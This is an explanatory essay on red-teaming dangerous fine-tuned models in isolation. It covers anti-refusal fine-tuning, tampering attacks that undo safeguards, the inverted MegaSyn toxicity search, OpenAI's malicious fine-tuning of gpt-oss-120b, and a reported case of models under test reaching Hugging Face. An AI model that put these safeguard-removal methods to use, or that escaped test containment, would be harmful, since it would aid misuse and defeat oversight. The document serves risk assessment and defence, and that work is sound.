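# Testing dangerous fine-tuned AI models in isolation

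## What it means to test a dangerous fine-tuned model, and what can leak

AI developers, and the government bodies that check their work, sometimes build a deliberately dangerous version of an AI model to measure how much harm it could help someone do. They may remove its safeguards, train it further in a harmful skill, or both. They use the results to judge whether they can safely release the original model and how closely they need to guard it. The test version may be more dangerous than anything the developer would offer the public, so they run it in isolation, separated from other systems so that nothing passes in or out except by approved routes.

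### Training, refusals and filters

Most of these tests concern large language models. Such a model consists of a program and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that the program uses to turn text into more text. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further. Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, they adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting how passages in an enormous body of text continue. For gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, that text contained trillions of words and word fragments. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run took 2.1 million processor-hours.

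Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples or tasks. It also changes the weights. A harmless example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by fine-tuning its earlier model GPT-3. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described the difference between the two in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a random webpage. InstructGPT answered in one simple sentence about people who went to the Moon and sent back pictures.

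To get there, OpenAI had people write sample answers and rank the model's outputs, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its scores to adjust GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training, and describes the effect as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. Pre-training supplies most of a model's ability, and a much smaller second stage decides much of how the model uses it. Anyone who obtains the weights can therefore change how the model behaves without repeating the pre-training.

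OpenAI also noted that a model that follows instructions better may follow harmful ones better too. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. A helpful-only model complies with nearly all requests because its developers left out or undid refusal training. Many companies also add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them.

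### From refusals to the need for a dangerous version

Developers who release a model commonly report how often it refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study from OpenAI, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker has no reason to leave unchanged. A model may refuse to help with a weapon because it knows nothing useful, or because it was trained to withhold what it knows. The refusal rate can be the same in both cases, but the model that withholds knowledge is much more dangerous after retraining.

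Anyone with suitable hardware and some skill can retrain an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a user can trivially disable any filter outside the model, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards inside it. The developer also can't take the model back. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned its users to the previous version. It can't do that for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

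Researchers have tried to build models that resist retraining, so far with modest success. Developers often report that their defences survive thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack them, the best withstand several hundred steps. They add that even a few thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to get suitable training data. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models by nine methods, running 40 trials of each method on each model to find the most damaging settings. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The worst attack raised all 21 models'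 scores for harmful replies above 0.74, including those of five versions that other researchers had hardened in advance. These were small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, but the result gives no evidence that refusals are durable.

Closed models, which a company keeps on its own servers, are better protected, but outsiders can sometimes fine-tune them too. Thieves may take the weights, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service to customers. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which as few as ten examples were enough to break the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed model.

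The risk of a base model therefore includes the risk of whatever someone could cheaply turn it into. Cost matters because an attacker with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch, without the released model. A release adds danger only to the extent that it saves an attacker work. Analysts call this added danger the marginal risk and measure it against what existing models and tools already make possible. They call the total the absolute risk.

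Nobody can tell what a retrained model can do by examining the original, so someone has to make the retrained version and test it. Che and colleagues compare this with structural engineering, where engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load. OpenAI agrees that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight model should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it. Before releasing gpt-oss, it tried to make a version of the model that was as dangerous as possible. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a comparable test before release.

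### Why failure proves less than success

A test can show that a model is able to do a harmful task, but not that it is unable to, because other testers or methods might get it to succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore treats every test result as a lower bound on ability. In one of its examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a benchmark's set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies a model with tools and feeds results back to it, and the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

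Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the methods the institute uses: better prompts, adjusted settings, scaffolding, ways around the safeguards, and fine-tuning. The institute concedes that it has a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker could.

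Fine-tuning can expose abilities that prompts miss. Che and colleagues applied eight "unlearning" methods, meant to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology, to a small Llama model. The most successful method cut the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised accuracy only to 28%, while the best of six attacks that altered the weights or the model's internal activity raised it to 66%. A tester who used only prompts would have reported that the knowledge was gone, even though 16 steps of fine-tuning could be enough to recover it. One of the eight methods kept accuracy at or below 36% under every attack, but it impaired the model's ability to write fluent text.

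Stronger elicitation still cannot prove that an ability is absent, but it makes a failure to find one stronger evidence. To judge the risk of misuse, testers only have to draw out more of the model's abilities than the attackers they are worried about could. If they start from a version without safeguards, train it with better methods and more computing power than those attackers have, and still fail, then the attackers will probably fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that it holds in practice. They think it extremely likely that current tests overlook important threats, and they note that a state may have expertise the testers lack. Publishing the weights also removes much of the testers' advantage, since attackers can then experiment on the same model. An open-weight model stays in circulation while people invent better scaffolding for it, so a reassuring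 result becomes weaker evidence over time.

Tests can also overstate danger. The AI Security Institute practises elicitation on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, because using the same tasks for both would inflate the result. Measuring only a model's willingness to help can also mislead, since Hossain and colleagues found that the harshest tampering could produce models that looked very harmful on that measure but had lost much of their ability to give useful help. Testers most want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than without it. Measuring it directly takes slow experiments with human participants, on tasks chosen to be harmless.

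### Removing a filter is different from training a skill

Reports of such tests often describe a model as "without safeguards", which can mean several things. If testers switch off a classifier, the weights are unchanged, so the model may still refuse, and anything harmful it does is something it could already do. In a helpful-only version, the weights have been changed so that the model no longer habitually refuses, but its developers have not tried to teach it anything new. Training in a harmful domain may add skill. Wallace and colleagues therefore keep anti-refusal training separate from domain training. The AI Security Institute asks developers for a helpful-only version, a way to turn safeguards off and on, and access to fine-tuning.

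The difference affects what a test can show about the base model. If a model fails a test with its filters off, that is weak evidence about what it could do after a month of specialised training. If it succeeds, it has the ability without retraining, and a thief with the weights would have that ability immediately. Retraining also adds a hazard that switching off filters does not, because it creates new weights that someone could steal, possibly those of a more dangerous model.

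### Three ways out of a test

Leakage here means anything escaping from the test, most obviously the model's weights. An outsider may steal them, an employee may pass them on, or a developer may publish them by mistake. The loss is permanent because the new holder can copy the weights, and they can also run the model without filters or train it further. Barnett and Thiergart report that experts believe determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

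Hazardous information can spread even if the model's weights don't leak. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists results, test datasets and elicitation techniques among the things testers should be careful about sharing. Other people can fine-tune their own models on a dataset written to measure a dangerous skill. A result alone may also help them. The paper compares this to the atomic bomb, where knowing that such a weapon could work was arguably worth more to a rival than any technical detail. Much of this leakage would come through ordinary scientific publication. To limit it, Wallace and colleagues described their training only in outline and withheld the retrained weights.

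A model with tools can also cause harm during a test by acting outside it. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other machines might end with the model doing so. A real case of models acting outside a test followed in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, according to a public notice from Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

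A model that only exchanges text with its testers cannot reach anything by itself. Its output does harm when someone uses it or feeds it to another system. The model needs the same controls as a secure archive: few people with access, protected storage for the weights and transcripts, and care over what the testers publish. The AI Security Institute describes similar controls, with named lists of staff who see only what their role requires, code names for companies and tests, and regular attempts to break into its own systems.

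None of that stops an agent, a model that can run code, use passwords or send requests over a network. An agent may cross a boundary without any thief or careless employee, and faster than a person watching can react. The test harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does, is then part of the containment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) classes tests with such access as higher-risk, along with tests in which safeguards are reduced or disabled. It calls for tight permissions, passwords that expire quickly and shutdown procedures that operators have rehearsed, and it cautions against relying solely on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards. That caution applies especially to a dangerous version, because the testers may have removed its built-in safeguards. Even a text-only model needs this second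 set of controls once it is given a web browser.

### The case against building it

The main objection is that the testers create the hazard they set out to study. Shevlane and colleagues take this seriously, and distinguish following a known method, such as ordinary fine-tuning of an existing model, from work that would itself count as a research contribution. They say the second kind is arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new abilities in order to study them, and suggest that it may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

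The objection is therefore weak when a public recipe and a few hours of computing can turn an already downloadable model into a dangerous one, because one more copy on a secure server adds little to the danger in the world. It is strong when a leading developer applies its best training methods and private expert data to a model nobody else holds, since a leak would give attackers something they could not have made. Unfortunately, for the reasons given above, it would also be most reassuring if this kind of training failed to make the model dangerous, so the tests that provide the strongest evidence tend to be the ones where a leak would be most harmful.

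Whoever proposes such a test should be able to name a decision that its result could change. The clearest example is the release of open weights, which cannot be undone, so the test has to come first. They should also explain why a safer experiment, such as a harmless stand-in task or a helpful-only version with no extra training, would not settle the matter. If they go ahead, they need to try hard, because a half-hearted attempt still produces a hazardous model, and its failure doesn't show that a stronger attempt would fail. Security has to fit the fine-tuned model, since the AI Security Institute acknowledges that evaluators' work may lead to systems that pose higher risks than the originals. Barnett and Thiergart add that theft of the weights can invalidate the case for releasing a model if that case rests on the testers having had better access than any attacker.

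## A drug-design model pointed at toxic molecules

In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses machine learning to look for treatments for rare diseases, reversed the purpose of its drug-design software to find out how someone could misuse it. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to speak at a conference on technologies that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Before the invitation, Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and Sean Ekins, its chief executive, had never considered that their work might be relevant to the subject. They published the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

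### Reversing a preference

The software, MegaSyn, has two main parts. A generator, trained on many known molecules, produces plausible new ones, and scoring models predict their properties from their structure. The scores then steer what the generator produces next. Normally, a molecule scores higher if it is predicted to act on the target disease and lower if it is predicted to be toxic. For the experiment, the team made predicted toxicity raise the score too. Urbina told Chemistry World that this came down to flipping an inequality symbol in the code.

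The team also steered the search towards compounds resembling VX, a nerve agent that can kill in doses of a few milligrams. In less than six hours the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Checking against public databases, the team recognised VX itself and many other known chemical warfare agents, although none of these were in the training data. Many of the unfamiliar molecules had a higher predicted toxicity than VX.

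This was more a change of objective than fine-tuning in the usual sense. The team changed what the software searched for, and the software already had the necessary chemical knowledge. The team left out the details that would show how much the generator's weights changed.

### What happened to the list

Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they decided not to narrow down the results by computer or test any of the substances. They also didn't make any of the molecules or use software that plans how to make them.

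They also held back details of the method, which only the journal's reviewers could see. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recounts that Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission and that the editor and reviewers then cut more details. After this five-month process, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the authors.

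The team wrote in the paper that they could easily erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. However, in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022), Urbina described encrypting the file of molecules, and Ekins said it was still on Urbina's machine. White House officials asked for the data at a briefing in March 2022, but Ekins refused, as he had refused other scientists. He feared chemists would pick out the molecules that were easiest to make.

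It is not entirely clear how isolated this work was. The paper says the software ran on an in-house server, while Urbina told Radiolab he was using a 2015 Mac. He may have started the job on one and run it on the other. Radiolab's presenter, rather than Urbina or his co-authors, described the computer holding the list as "air gapped", meaning physically cut off from the internet. The paper doesn't describe the network connection, the backups or who else could log in.

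Reporters also made the predictions sound more definite than they were. HotHardware did so in its headline, *Researchers Claim An AI Developed 40K Lethal Chemical Weapons*. A podcast notice by Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, described a model that could design thousands of weapons at least as toxic as VX. Even Radiolab's word "recipes" is an overstatement, since the list did not explain how to make the molecules.

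### How much follows from the list

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab that the paper was too alarmist. Making a compound that exists only as a design takes time, money and rare skill, and scientists who tried to make known agents more harmful often failed. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, adds that no model can reliably assess whether a molecule is feasible and affordable to make. Toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs. He sees little demand for new nerve agents because the existing ones are lethal enough.

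Nobody checked the predicted toxicity in a laboratory either. Urbina conceded that the list would contain false positives, and there is reason to expect many. A generator that searches for high scores will find molecules that really are toxic, but also molecules whose toxicity the scoring model overestimates. Urbina and his colleagues report that the new molecules lay in a region entirely separate from the toxicity model's training data, and predictions tend to be least reliable that far from the data. Urbina took the reappearance of known warfare agents as a sign that the software was searching in the right place. That is fair, but the team had pointed it towards VX-like compounds, so the rediscoveries are much weaker evidence that the unfamiliar molecules are toxic.

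The researchers say their finding was how easy the change was. Urbina told The Verge that much of what they used was freely available and that someone with the right programming skills could probably build something similar in a weekend. He also said that synthesis would be a further barrier and that he did not expect AI-driven chemical warfare soon. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, likewise treats the ease of redirecting the software as the experiment's finding, rather than the toxicity of any particular structure.

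Critics mostly accept that reversing the model's objective was easy. Von Csefalvay calls the reversal trivial and says practitioners had long known about it. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the field's shock surprised him more than the result did, since trying the opposite objective is a natural test of how a system could be abused. The main disagreement is over how much a fast generator helps attackers. It helps if a shortage of candidate molecules is holding them back, but another 40,000 candidates add little if the difficulty lies in making and using a chemical.

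The experiment cannot settle this, because it stopped at design and did not measure uplift. The claim that the work was easy also needs qualifying, because Urbina and his colleagues knew chemistry and had already built a generator and toxicity models. Urbina thought that someone who knew no chemistry would probably generate little of use. The result is good evidence that a specialist company can redirect its tools overnight, but weaker evidence about anyone else. It is also stronger evidence about this kind of software than about MegaSyn, which adds little risk if free tools and data would do the same job, as Urbina and his colleagues argue.

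### No refusals to remove

Testers often have to undo a language model's refusal training before they can measure what it can do. MegaSyn had no refusal training. It penalised toxicity in order to produce better drugs, and this penalty protected people only as long as the user wanted a safe drug. The company could not have removed the software's ability to predict toxicity without damaging the product, because it needed those predictions to avoid toxic molecules. More accurate predictions make the software better at designing safe drugs, but also more dangerous if someone reverses the penalty to favour toxicity.

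The list was itself a hazard, and it could easily leak. As text, 40,000 structures would take up only a few megabytes, small enough to email, and a recipient could read them without MegaSyn or any knowledge of machine learning. Such a file therefore needs, at a minimum, encryption and a short list of people with access. Deleting the altered software would not remove copies of the list that had already been made. Checking the results can also leak them, since a query to an online database may disclose the structure to the database's operator. Using a local copy of the database avoids this.

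If anyone could recreate the list, as the team says, encrypting it protects less than it seems to. Encryption still makes sense, because it takes almost no effort, and a finished list would save work and might tempt people who would never have run the search. But the team could have avoided most of the problem by having the program record only the number of high-scoring molecules and the matches with known agents, and discard the unfamiliar structures unseen. Those results would have been enough to show how easily the software could be redirected.

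Publication was another way for dangerous information to get out. The paper included no molecules from the new part of the list, but it reported that the reversal worked. Urbina said he and his colleagues had gone back and forth over publishing, and decided that someone hostile was probably already thinking about it. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that they were right to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. Ekins has since become more doubtful. In his slides, he asks whether such work should be done at all, and recommends weighing benefits against risks before starting and planning in advance how to share the results.

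### Safeguards for chemical design models since 2022

The paper's main technical proposal was to keep such models on the developer's server and have users send requests to them. Ekins told Scientific American that the developer could then control who used the model, how many molecules they could generate and whether the software would search only for molecules with low toxicity. These controls can work for a commercial product like MegaSyn, but not for a model that anyone can download and alter.

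In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) compare safeguards applied when a model is used, when it is trained and when its data are prepared. They note that restrictions on existing models do not stop people from training their own on sensitive data, and they propose a safeguard applied to the data. Simply leaving out the most hazardous compounds may not be enough, because a model could still extrapolate to them from milder ones. MegaSyn's rediscovery of agents missing from its training data also suggests this. Developers of some biological sequence models have relied on similar omissions.

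Campbell and colleagues instead keep the sensitive entries and corrupt them to try to make a model's average squared error much larger for sensitive molecules than for all others. That error combines variance, which is how much predictions scatter from one trained model to another, and squared bias, which reflects how far off they are on average. In theory, adding random noise to the measured values mainly increases variance. Replacing the molecules with similar ones should also increase bias, because it flattens the relationship the model learns between structure and property.

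Campbell and colleagues tried this on artificial data and then on real measurements of how readily compounds dissolve in fat, a harmless stand-in for toxicity. They found that the noise increased both kinds of error in the sensitive region, while omitting the data failed to prevent extrapolation. They tested only a few types of model and don't claim the method would stop a state, which could produce its own data. The noise would also hurt honest users, since drug developers need accurate warnings about toxicity. Adding noise now also won't change the clean datasets that people have already downloaded.

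Developers of working systems have mostly used simpler measures. *BatGPT-Chem*, a paper on a language model for chemistry, reports removing listed hazardous molecules from the training data by exact matching and then filtering the descriptions by keyword. It found no known toxic, addictive or explosive molecules in the model's answers to 500 high-risk prompts. But a check for known molecules can miss new ones, and the test relied on prompts alone. Screening of the model's outputs was planned but not yet in place.

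*HybridMolGen*, which describes a molecule generator, acknowledges that its method could produce toxic compounds. Its developers filter the outputs with models that predict toxicity. They promise safety constraints on the released versions and also plan to publish trained weights. The filter helps prevent accidents, but it relies on the same kind of prediction that Urbina's team inverted to look for toxic molecules, and a user who runs the generator independently may be able to leave the filter out. *Assay2Mol* (2025), which describes a tool that uses language models to propose drug molecules, notes that people could use public toxicity data to guide many existing generators, so the danger is not specific to this one. Its developers expect the tool's structured prompts to limit what it can generate, but they had not formally studied whether it raises or lowers the risk compared with the underlying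 language models.

In 2022 Urbina complained that he had never seen a machine-learning paper on toxic chemistry with a section on misuse. A standard checklist now includes a question about whether authors describe safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Several papers state that their work carries no such risk or needs no safeguards, including *Unified Guidance for Geometry-Conditioned Molecular Generation* (2025), *NEAT* (2025), *On the Selectivity of Generative Models in Structure-Based Drug Design* (2026) and *Learning Generative Dynamics for 3D Molecule Generation via Sequential Neuro-Symbolic Constraints* (2026). *Probe Before You Edit* (2026) discusses the risk in an appendix but documents no safeguards for release. These five papers are too few to show what is typical, and their answers may be right, but none mentions trying the model with its objective reversed,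 which took Urbina's team one night in 2021.

The difficulty of making the chemicals may still be the strongest protection. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review of newer AI systems in chemistry, says this work currently requires specialised equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill, but warns that such systems are gradually overcoming these limits. This matters most where a language model can direct laboratory equipment. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends that the model be able to propose actions but not have the authority to carry them out, and advises against relying on a second generative model to approve them. Identity checks, limits on the chemicals in stock, lists of permitted actions and an independent emergency stop would stand between the proposal and the equipment.

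## OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing it

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) ran a small version of such a test on Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, 17 people posed as bioterrorists and asked two versions of the model how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Meta's own chat version almost always refused. Spicyboros, which other developers had fine-tuned for about $200 to ignore such limits, nearly always tried to answer. Nobody gathered everything they needed in the one to three hours available, though one participant came very close. The researchers also spent about $20 fine-tuning Spicyboros on virology papers, which did not noticeably improve it. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread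 the ability to acquire pandemic viruses. They argued that Llama 2 helped by making information faster and easier to get, not by revealing secrets. But they had no comparison group using only the internet, so they could not show how much the model added to an ordinary web search. An online essay, *Propaganda or Science*, criticized the case against open models for relying on an experiment without a control group. One of the researchers, posting as a g, agreed that a group limited to Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one and decided against it. OpenAI did include such a group in a study of GPT-4, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which randomly assigned 100 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4.

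In 2025, OpenAI faced the same worry about its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They published the study on 5 August 2025, the date on the model card, and later presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They scored the fine-tuned model on tests and compared it with other AI models and, in biology, with human experts, but they did not measure how much it helped people.

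OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to "High", a capability threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could do without it. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would advance the biology capabilities of open-weight models. It left out the policy's remaining category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from High in that category and some extra fine-tuning was unlikely to make it reach the threshold.

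### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The result depends heavily on who is assumed to do the retraining. Wallace and colleagues imagined someone with strong machine-learning skills, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this person could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would not need OpenAI's weights.

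The imagined attacker's seven-figure budget is generous. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues put the rent for a server with eight processors at $15 to $25 an hour. At that rate, the 2.1 million processor-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4 million to $6.6 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. Those prices were for an older chip, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attacker lacks know-how and data more than money.

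OpenAI then gave this attacker OpenAI's own software for training reasoning models, which no outsider has. That makes a failure to reach High more reassuring about less able groups, though not about a state with its own experts and secret data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the experiment, notes that it also doesn't cover the case of a biology start-up. Such a company might heavily retrain the model for honest reasons and publish the new weights, which other people could then build on.

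That case matters because attackers can use a model that someone else has retrained. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides potential users into four groups, from ordinary users who never work with the weights directly to organisations with resources like a developer's. It notes that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Even an assessment mainly concerned with amateurs should therefore start from the most capable group likely to publish its work.

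### How the training worked

Wallace and colleagues mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They started from a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b that had already had a lot of this training on general tasks, so they expected improvements in particular skills rather than a large jump in overall ability.

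OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, using a grader that rewarded compliance. After modest tuning, the model refused almost none of these requests. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions stayed about the same, so the training had not damaged its general ability. According to OpenAI's model card, the company had used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other recent models.

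For biology, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and trained it to switch between reasoning and searching, because its earlier work had shown that browsing raised scores on tests of biological risk. The training data included public sets of biology questions, OpenAI's own sets, examples of good browsing, and more data for training the model not to refuse. In early trials, the model fell furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI also used o3, one of its closed models, to help produce practice material for that skill. Assembling all this took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

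The cyber training used 264 "capture the flag" challenges of high-school, college and unclassified difficulty. In these contest puzzles, the player breaks into a practice program to find a hidden piece of text. Wallace and colleagues kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public set to decide when to stop training. The model worked in a container (a walled-off software environment) with a command line and common security tools, and it also had a browser.

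The model could have used the browser to cheat, since people post solutions to these contests online. Wallace and colleagues had o3 list the sites that held solutions, then blocked those sites and any page containing the hidden text. They saw no cheating through the browser. They present these blocks as a way to keep the scores valid, and do not describe what else limited the model's access to the internet. A list of blocked sites is a weak form of isolation, because the model can still reach any site not on it.

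### What changed in biology

The biology training raised the model's scores substantially on several tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. On a set of long written questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

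The table shows how the retrained model did on OpenAI's four main biology tests. The open-weight rivals were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained model against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on creating a threat | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | below | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
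| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above |

The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% for practical know-how comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. A single expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model OpenAI tested beat that. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used themselves, altered so that nobody could find them online. The 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 researchers with doctorates. On that test, both the original and the retrained gpt-oss were clearly better than the other open-weight models, which is the strongest sign in the study that the release added something new.

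SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio rated the retrained model below o3 in reliability and depth.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately made the comparison with open-weight rivals uneven. They did not retrain the other models and gave most of them no browser, so the scores understate what an attacker could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. That is the safer error when deciding whether to release it, but the worst case for the other models remains unknown.

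All of these tests are indirect measures of the ability to make a weapon. Most consist of harmless questions about steps where people tend to get stuck, and they are text-only, whereas much laboratory work depends on seeing what has happened. A good score does not show that a novice could carry out the work. A poor score at finding errors is somewhat reassuring, since a novice would often need help finding them, but the tests cannot show how much help is enough.

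### Why the cyber training did little

On professional-level challenges, the cyber version scored slightly better than the original, but within the margin of error, and about three points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five cyber ranges, which are imitation networks where a model has to chain several steps to reach a goal. Every model scored 0% without hints, but OpenAI's two accounts differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that the models scored 0% unless they had hints, while according to a caption in the model card, no model solved any scenario even with them.

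Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and from the browser, but neither helped in the cyber tests. The original gpt-oss had never refused a task in those tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing produced useful information for the task only 4% of the time. Much biological knowledge is written down and can be found by searching, but a contest puzzle usually requires the player to work out what is wrong with one particular program.

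Most of the model's mistakes were also unrelated to security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, made little use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. An earlier stage of training had already covered these general skills at length, and a few hundred contest puzzles added little.

Wallace and colleagues tried other methods as well. They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and they had it propose several next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

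This is limited reassurance. If the bottleneck is general competence at long tasks, ordinary progress will remove it, and a later open-weight model could be dangerous in cybersecurity without any malicious training. The study also does not show that fine-tuning for cyber attacks fails in general, because it covers only one model, whose training set included no real, previously unknown software flaws.

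### Seven attempts or 367

An attacker who fails can try again, so Wallace and colleagues also asked how much repeated attempts alone could raise the model's chance of success. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 20%, that chance is about 74% after six attempts and passes 75% on the seventh, when it reaches about 79%.

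Their own estimate for the professional challenges was 367 attempts. The simple formula is wrong because it assumes every challenge is equally hard. Suppose instead that a test has 100 challenges, and the model always solves 20 of them but solves each of the other 80 only once in 300 attempts. Its average on a single attempt is still about 20%. After seven attempts it has solved only about 22 challenges, because it solved the easy ones on the first attempt and seven attempts are rarely enough to solve a hard one. It needs about 350 attempts to reach 75. If it could never solve the hard challenges, it would not reach 75 with any number of attempts.

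These figures are invented, but the formula Wallace and colleagues fitted to their results allows for the same effect. They replaced k with k^α, where an α below 1 means each further attempt counts for less than the one before. With p at 20%, for example, and an α of about 0.31, 367 real attempts would count as about six independent ones.

They describe the estimate as naive, and it is probably very uncertain. The model card reports 16 attempts at each challenge. If they fitted the curve to that many attempts, the estimate of 367 lies far beyond the data, and a small change in α would change it greatly.

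Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably alert its defenders. But someone searching published software for flaws on their own computers can fail 366 times without anybody noticing, and Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced group might do this. A score based on one attempt, or even twelve, is therefore a better measure of the risk of an intrusion than of the risk of someone quietly finding a new flaw.

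### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than it had in earlier releases, because a developer can do almost nothing about misuse once the weights are public. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little risk in biology and that the overall marginal risk was small. By contrast, OpenAI's High threshold tests absolute risk, because whether a model reaches it doesn't depend on what other companies have released.

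A model that gives dangerous help with biology has a high absolute risk, but its marginal risk is close to zero if an equally good model is already free to download. A model may also be far better than anything else available and still be too weak to cause harm.

Marginal risk also depends on when a model is released. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through the work. It cites the strength of these newer models as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field. The same weights would therefore have counted as a larger step a few weeks earlier.

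In the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most help an attacker could get by tricking a closed model. This is a reasonable way to compare ability, but two models with equal scores can pose different risks, because OpenAI keeps control of o3 after release but not of gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

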